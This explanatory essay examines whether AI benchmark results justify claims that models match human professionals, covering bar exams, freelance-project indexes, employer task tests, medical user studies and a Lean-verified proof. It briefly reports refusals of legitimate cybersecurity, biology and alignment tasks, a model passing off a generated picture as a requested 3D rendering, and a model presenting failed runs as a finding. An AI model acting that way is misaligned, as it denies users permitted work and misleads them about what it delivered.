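| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A model and an expert could both score 95% on a benchmark of separate tasks, but the expert could finish 79% of whole jobs and the model only 59%, because the expert is better at catching mistakes. A benchmark that marks only first answers can't show this difference.

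The other two assumptions also make 36% too pessimistic for many jobs. If a job can survive one failed step, the success rate is 74%. Failures also often share a cause, such as a misunderstood request, so they cluster in the same jobs. In the extreme case where 5% of jobs go wrong at every step and the rest at none, the model finishes 95% of jobs. But checking doesn't help with a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to the wrong client.

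### The bar exam

The most famous claim that AI matches human professionals was based on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile. Newspapers reported that the model had beaten 90% of aspiring lawyers.

Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile seemed to come from figures for the February exam in Illinois. Most graduates take the exam in July, and many February test-takers have already failed it once, so they tend to score lower. Martínez compared the same score of 298 with the scores of other groups.

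| Comparison group | GPT-4's approximate percentile |
|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | 90th |
| July test takers in Illinois | Below the 69th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd |
| People who passed | 48th |

On the essays alone, GPT-4 scored at about the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers and the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but found problems with how the graders marked its written answers, so even its score of 298 is uncertain.

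A comparison of GPT-4 with lawyers should use only the people who passed the bar exam, since the others aren't lawyers. Among those who passed, the model was about average, which is still remarkable for 2023. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and its rank matters only as an example of how much a percentile can change with the comparison group when the score stays the same.

Even an undisputed 90th-percentile score on the bar exam wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 could practice law. Half of the exam's marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and another 30% from six short essays. The remaining 20% come from two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo, for which the examiners supply a file with all the facts and a small library with all the law. A practicing lawyer has to find the law and get the facts from a client who may be confused or lying. An essay writer can state a legal rule from memory without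 citing a case, so a tendency to invent cases doesn't lower the score. In June 2023, a judge imposed a $5,000 fine on two New York lawyers and their firm after they filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Exam scores can be a poor measure of professional skill in people too. Many excellent lawyers who have spent twenty years in one specialty would probably fail the bar exam if they took it tomorrow, because they have forgotten the other subjects it covers.

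### Whole freelance projects

Some newer tests use complete pieces of paid work. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

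Three graders compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Projects get no partial credit, so an excellent floor plan with a missing file fails.

In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six small projects together worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Many failures were basic, with 35.7% of the AI deliverables incomplete and 17.6% containing corrupted or unusable files. In one kind of failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

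The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise up to July, because the testers also improved the agents' setup. Each agent got up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a critic, opening the files and comparing them with the brief as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, since agents tend to overrate their own work. This kind of checking weakens the twenty-step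 calculation.

The newer results also contradict a simple version of that calculation. If a project that took a person twice as long had twice as many independent and necessary steps, a model that completed 15.8% of the shorter projects would complete only 2.5% of the longer ones (0.158²). But for the three models tested in July, success didn't fall as human working time increased. If anything, it rose slightly. The mix of projects probably explains this. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but the models still couldn't do it, while they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. In GDPval, success did fall as tasks got longer, so how length affects success depends on the type of work.

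A second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either, so 41.3% doesn't mean that the model is less than half as good as a freelancer. As with GDPval's win-or-tie rate, an equally good professional would score between 50% and 100%, depending on the number of ties. Fable 5.2 was still below that range, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 47% based on 240 projects. The professionals' work was probably also better than average, because freelancers chose which past projects to offer and the researchers kept fewer than half of those they collected. Nobody has published how often a randomly chosen freelancer would pass.

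The graders may have been too lenient or too strict in close cases. They spent 11.4 minutes on a typical comparison, which is short for a project that took days, so they could have missed hidden faults. In 2025 they agreed 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about as often. Their agreement will be more informative now that the best model passes two projects in five.

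Replacing human graders with an AI grader doesn't work yet. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had adjusted to fit earlier models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3% of them. In one case, the client wanted a rendering of a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. To catch the fake, a grader had to open the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen.

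In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems were "far from capable of autonomously performing the diverse demands of remote labor." That was a fair description of the agents they had tested. Skeptics used the result to argue that progress on exam-like benchmarks hardly carried over to paid work. This argument has lost most of its force, since the best model's success rate on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. People still cite the old figure. On 8 November 2026, the day before Anthropic announced the 41.3% result, a reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter gave 2.5% as the best.

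Objections based on task scope have lasted better. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and every brief contains enough information to finish the job. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI that scored 100% might still do worse than people at the excluded work. That remains unknown, and the 2.5% figure is not evidence either way.

### An employer tests its own tasks

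The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A model's score is the share of requirements its work met, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). At 100%, Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October with 65% each.

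In the November round, Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, so a headline writer could truthfully claim either that AI had reached "human level" or that it had not.

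A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone who didn't know the subject might have published that finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from and still produced a graph too cluttered to read.

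In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, accept their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for the twenty-step calculation because a model that judges its own work poorly will catch few of its mistakes.

No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task as soon as a model can do it, the models will always fail everything that remains. The test also requires work that is ready for use, and in most offices even a good employee's first draft comes back with comments. Grading employees' first drafts by the same requirements would show how much of the missing 18%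 is specific to the model.

Epoch's tasks are still separate assignments. ORGWorld, a benchmark described in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), tests agents on simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, so the top scores don't show that AI models in general can get through a working day.

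### When the user is part of the system

Many people use a model as an adviser, so the result also depends on what they tell it and what they do with its answer. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Then 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in these scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, typically a search engine.

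| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. When tested alone, the models had received the full scenario, written by a doctor who knew which details mattered. The participants had to decide what to mention, and their first messages often left out something important. Even when the model suggested a relevant condition, participants didn't always include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room.

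A score of 94.9% on the written scenarios is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a member of the public asks for help. But the study doesn't show that the models were worse than doctors at this, because no participant consulted a doctor by text message. A doctor would also have lost some information that way. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real terrible headache might describe it better or worse.

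All three models date from April and May 2024 and are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the percentages no longer describe what people get from an AI system. A newer model may be much better at asking for the details a patient forgot. But the basic problem persists, at least among professionals. In the NOHARM study, physicians who chatted with GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

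Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testing a model alone measures something different from testing people who work with it, and that the field often treats only the first as worth measuring. They accept that testing a model alone is a cheap way to screen its basic abilities, but want tests with real users for systems close to release. A claim that a chatbot "matches doctors" needs testing with real users if patients will use it without a doctor.

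### Low scores without a human score

Critics of parity claims can make the same mistake in reverse by treating a low score on a hard, realistic benchmark as proof that experts are better. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. When GDPx launched in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

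These results rank models against each other but include no human score, so they don't show how a model compares with experts. A model that scores 12% would be ahead of specialists who averaged 8% under the same conditions, but far behind specialists who averaged 90%. Readers may assume that experts would score close to 100%, as many people did with Humanity's Last Exam.

The low scores have other causes besides a lack of ability. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks hard enough to leave future models plenty of room to improve. Some models also lose points by refusing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment for safety reasons. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero at launch, but those tasks are graded all or nothing by default, so a lawyer who met 19 of a task's 20 requirements would also score zero.

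Refusals and strict grading do matter to a customer, who can't use a refused task or, sometimes, a document with one serious gap. The score is therefore evidence of what the models deliver. To support a claim about experts, SemiAnalysis would have to pay specialists to do the same tasks with the same tools, time and grading.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of European business decisions, does include decisions that involve other people. In one type of question, a manager has to plan a step that requires consulting a German works council. Experts wrote the 413 questions from their own experience, each with a checklist of points a good answer should cover. Other experts graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Human experts solved 92.4% of the questions they answered, and the best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9%.

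The conditions of that comparison favored the people, so it doesn't fully supply the missing evidence. They answered only 33 of the questions, and each person answered questions they had written themselves. An answer had to cover at least 60% of the checklist to count as solved. Unsurprisingly, people covered 94.9% of their own checklists, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5. They also had to rewrite each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, covered no more than 60% of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. This requirement favors points that models tend to miss.

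The experts had a much smaller lead on general quality, which the graders scored from 1 to 5. The experts scored 4.33 and Fable 5 scored 4.14. The graders also ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time. So the experts probably did have a real advantage over those models, but the 35-point gap in solved questions exaggerates it by an unknown amount. Arnal and colleagues could find out how much by asking the experts to answer each other's questions, as David Rein's team did for GPQA.

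## When a claim of parity holds

As with the last of the four questions, a difference between a model and an expert counts against a parity claim only if it would change the conclusion. Otherwise every parity claim would fail, because a model always differs from an expert in some way. A chess program, for example, examines millions of positions per second, which no grandmaster can do. This difference is irrelevant to whether the program will win, but it matters to whether a beginner can learn from the program, because it may offer only a move and a numerical evaluation of the position.

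Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they compare adults with infants and people with chimpanzees. Some of their methods also work for comparing experts with AI models.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, babies who drop their toys may understand that objects fall but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

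Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines. They can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. For example, image recognition networks that had to choose from a fixed list of labels used to label certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, which seemed bizarre. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their answers agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.

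The main objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always blame a low score on the prompt or the software around the model and claim that the model still has the ability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) also notes that researchers disagree about whether the distinction is useful for AI models.

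Firestone's answer is that an excuse can be tested. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the difference from human children was real. Similarly, nine image networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no unfair condition that would explain it. (Those networks are long obsolete.)

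A low score caused by a handicap, such as a short time limit, is a poor reason to reject a model if the user can remove the handicap. The score is a fair warning if the handicap will also be present in use, because users don't benefit from an ability that never shows up in the model's work.

### Unequal instructions and practice

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison that went wrong because people and models were tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on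 sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

The second comparison was fairer than the first even if the examples taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, because the people's training could have taught them the skill too. Such teaching is a stronger objection when only an expert could write the examples, as with some of the prompts that Perrett and colleagues discussed, because a customer without an expert shouldn't expect the same result.

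### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf define anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason, or refusing to recognize an ability because it differs from the human version. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure on a test always means the ability is missing.

Models matched or beat the average person on analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. If that is right, the shuffled version measured counting as well as analogy.

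The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be a real ability. A model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person does it that way, whereas a model that had only stored a huge table of sums couldn't, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. To tell the two apart, a tester has to try new sums, since how humanlike the procedure is doesn't settle whether the model can add.

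Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human thought is the only possible yardstick, because it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and because the models learned from human writing. They accept human thought as a starting point for research, but not as a requirement that a model has to meet.

Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports a more serious objection to parity claims, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. One impressive performance is evidence that a person can do much else, but not that a machine can, so a model that passes a licensing exam needs further tests. If it passes those too, its unfamiliar way of working is no longer a reason to doubt the results.

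Critics can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. An example is the 90% score attributed to experts on Humanity's Last Exam, which was never measured.

### Four conditions for replacing an expert on a task

A score supports using a system in an expert's place on a particular task if four conditions hold:

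1. Somebody can check the output for much less than it would cost to do the task.
2. The test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use.
3. The cost of errors has a limit, and somebody has measured it.
4. The score covers the whole task in question.

A very good check can make up for weakness elsewhere, even for low accuracy. Suppose each attempt costs m in fees and k to check, the check catches every mistake, and each attempt succeeds with probability w, independently of the others. The expected cost of one correct result is then

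(m + k) / w

With m = $3, k = $1 and a success rate of 1%, a correct result costs $400 on average, so the model could replace an expert who charges $1,000. This doesn't work if the model fails for the same reason every time, since more attempts would only waste money. In most professions, checking is slow and misses some mistakes, so the buyer also needs good evidence on the other three conditions.

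### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has unusually good ways to check results. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People and AI systems can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language, for a computer to check.

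On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional paper.

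The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not some other statement, and that several separate checking programs accept it. Two of those programs come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

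Someone has to check the statement as well as the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.

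The proof meets all four conditions for the task of proving this theorem. The check is extremely reliable, though it can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to check a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. The test matches real use because mathematicians wanted the theorem itself. A wrong step would only have wasted the time spent finding it, and the result covers the whole theorem. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how somebody found it, so it makes no difference whether Claude reasons like a mathematician or what it had read before.

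Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says the Riemann hypothesis was the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. His comment, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), answers the suspicion that AI developers try many famous problems and announce the few that happen to suit their models. He also expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested. That prediction is about work that meets the first condition, and mathematicians also do work that doesn't.

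Mathematicians have to understand proofs and explain them to others. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary prose, but it runs to more than 250,000 pages and they didn't release it, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese news site 科学网. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the result historic but is withholding its $1 million prize for a proof for now. Under the institute's rules, mathematicians must first understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

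None of this casts doubt on the theorem, but the proof can't establish that Claude matches mathematicians at explaining proofs or at choosing which problems are worth solving. Nor is this evidence that Claude explains proofs worse than mathematicians do, since nobody compared them. A mathematician and a model also produced the proof together. McBurnett quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open how far Claude would have got alone.

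### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and, as far as the team knew, unpublished. Many contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem adapts a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. This took an author of the original paper about a day, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days.

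With web access and software tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116.28, or about $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts rechecked those problems and found that Astra was right and their own solutions had subtle errors. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly dismissed two others as impossible. Each agent took the test only once in each setting, so these scores could vary by a few problems.

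Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents' calculating abilities "now match those of world experts even in specialized domains". No group of experts took the test, which would normally undermine a parity claim, but Astra's score is so high that a human score could hardly change the conclusion. The 95% Wilson interval for 49 out of 50 extends from about 90% to nearly 100%, so even an expert who made no mistakes would probably be no more than ten points ahead on similar problems.

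The experts' own solutions are also an informal human baseline. The experts made several errors on problems they had written themselves, while Astra got one problem wrong. This comparison isn't precise, because the experts may have been less careful than they would be with a paper. The rechecking also started from Astra's apparent mistakes, so it would have missed any error that Astra and an expert had both made. Shared errors are possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

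The evidence for the four conditions is good but incomplete. The problems are close to real research calculations, and the team didn't remove the ones AI could solve. The score also covers the whole calculation, from a short description to a number. But a new calculation has no answer key. A physicist could check special cases with known answers, or spend about $5 to have Opus repeat the work, though two models that agree may have made the same error. The team also didn't measure the consequences of a wrong answer.

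The results support the narrow claim that, for a few dollars, GPT-6 Astra will nearly always correctly complete a well-defined calculation that would take a specialist about a day. They don't support the wider claim that AI can do a theoretical physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues explain that before calculating anything, physicists have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something they can calculate. In the team's experience, agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they suggest are often uninteresting. The team acknowledges that it hasn't measured this and that other researchers may have had different experiences, so these observations don't refute the wider claim, which remains untested.

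### When "matches experts" is an understatement

A comparison of scale, like the one between the two oil spills, can also favor a model. Suppose a specialist's day costs $500 and Astra does the same work about as accurately for $2.33. Astra is then more than 200 times cheaper, and a headline saying it "matches" the specialist leaves out the most important difference. Having the specialist check the work for an hour would raise the cost to about $65, still less than a seventh of the cost of the specialist's day. At that price, a physicist could afford calculations that nobody would have paid for otherwise.

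The headline would also leave out Astra's range. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra comes close to being an expert who is the best at everything in this kind of calculation, whereas on other benchmarks such an expert is only hypothetical.

A low price is an advantage only if the work is good. On *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, Astra at its highest effort setting cost $26.91 per task on average. That is also very little by human standards, but it would save nothing if a physicist had to redo the project. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of digital projects, the best model's work was acceptable only 41.3% of the time. The software researcher Martin Monperrus therefore goes too far in writing that "human-competitive" is now a floor instead of a frontier for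 most digital tasks, though it is for chess and probably for calculations like these.

Similar care can improve a headline. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicted in the subtitle that people would remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI "had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yates may turn out to be right. But the subtitle leaves out Alpöge, and it moves from one theorem to mathematics as a whole. A version that the evidence supports would be:

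*Mathematician and AI prove the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, and computers confirm every step*

This is no less impressive than the original. The headline "AI matches mathematicians" would have been worse than either, because no mathematician had proved the theorem and nobody has compared Claude with mathematicians on the rest of their work.
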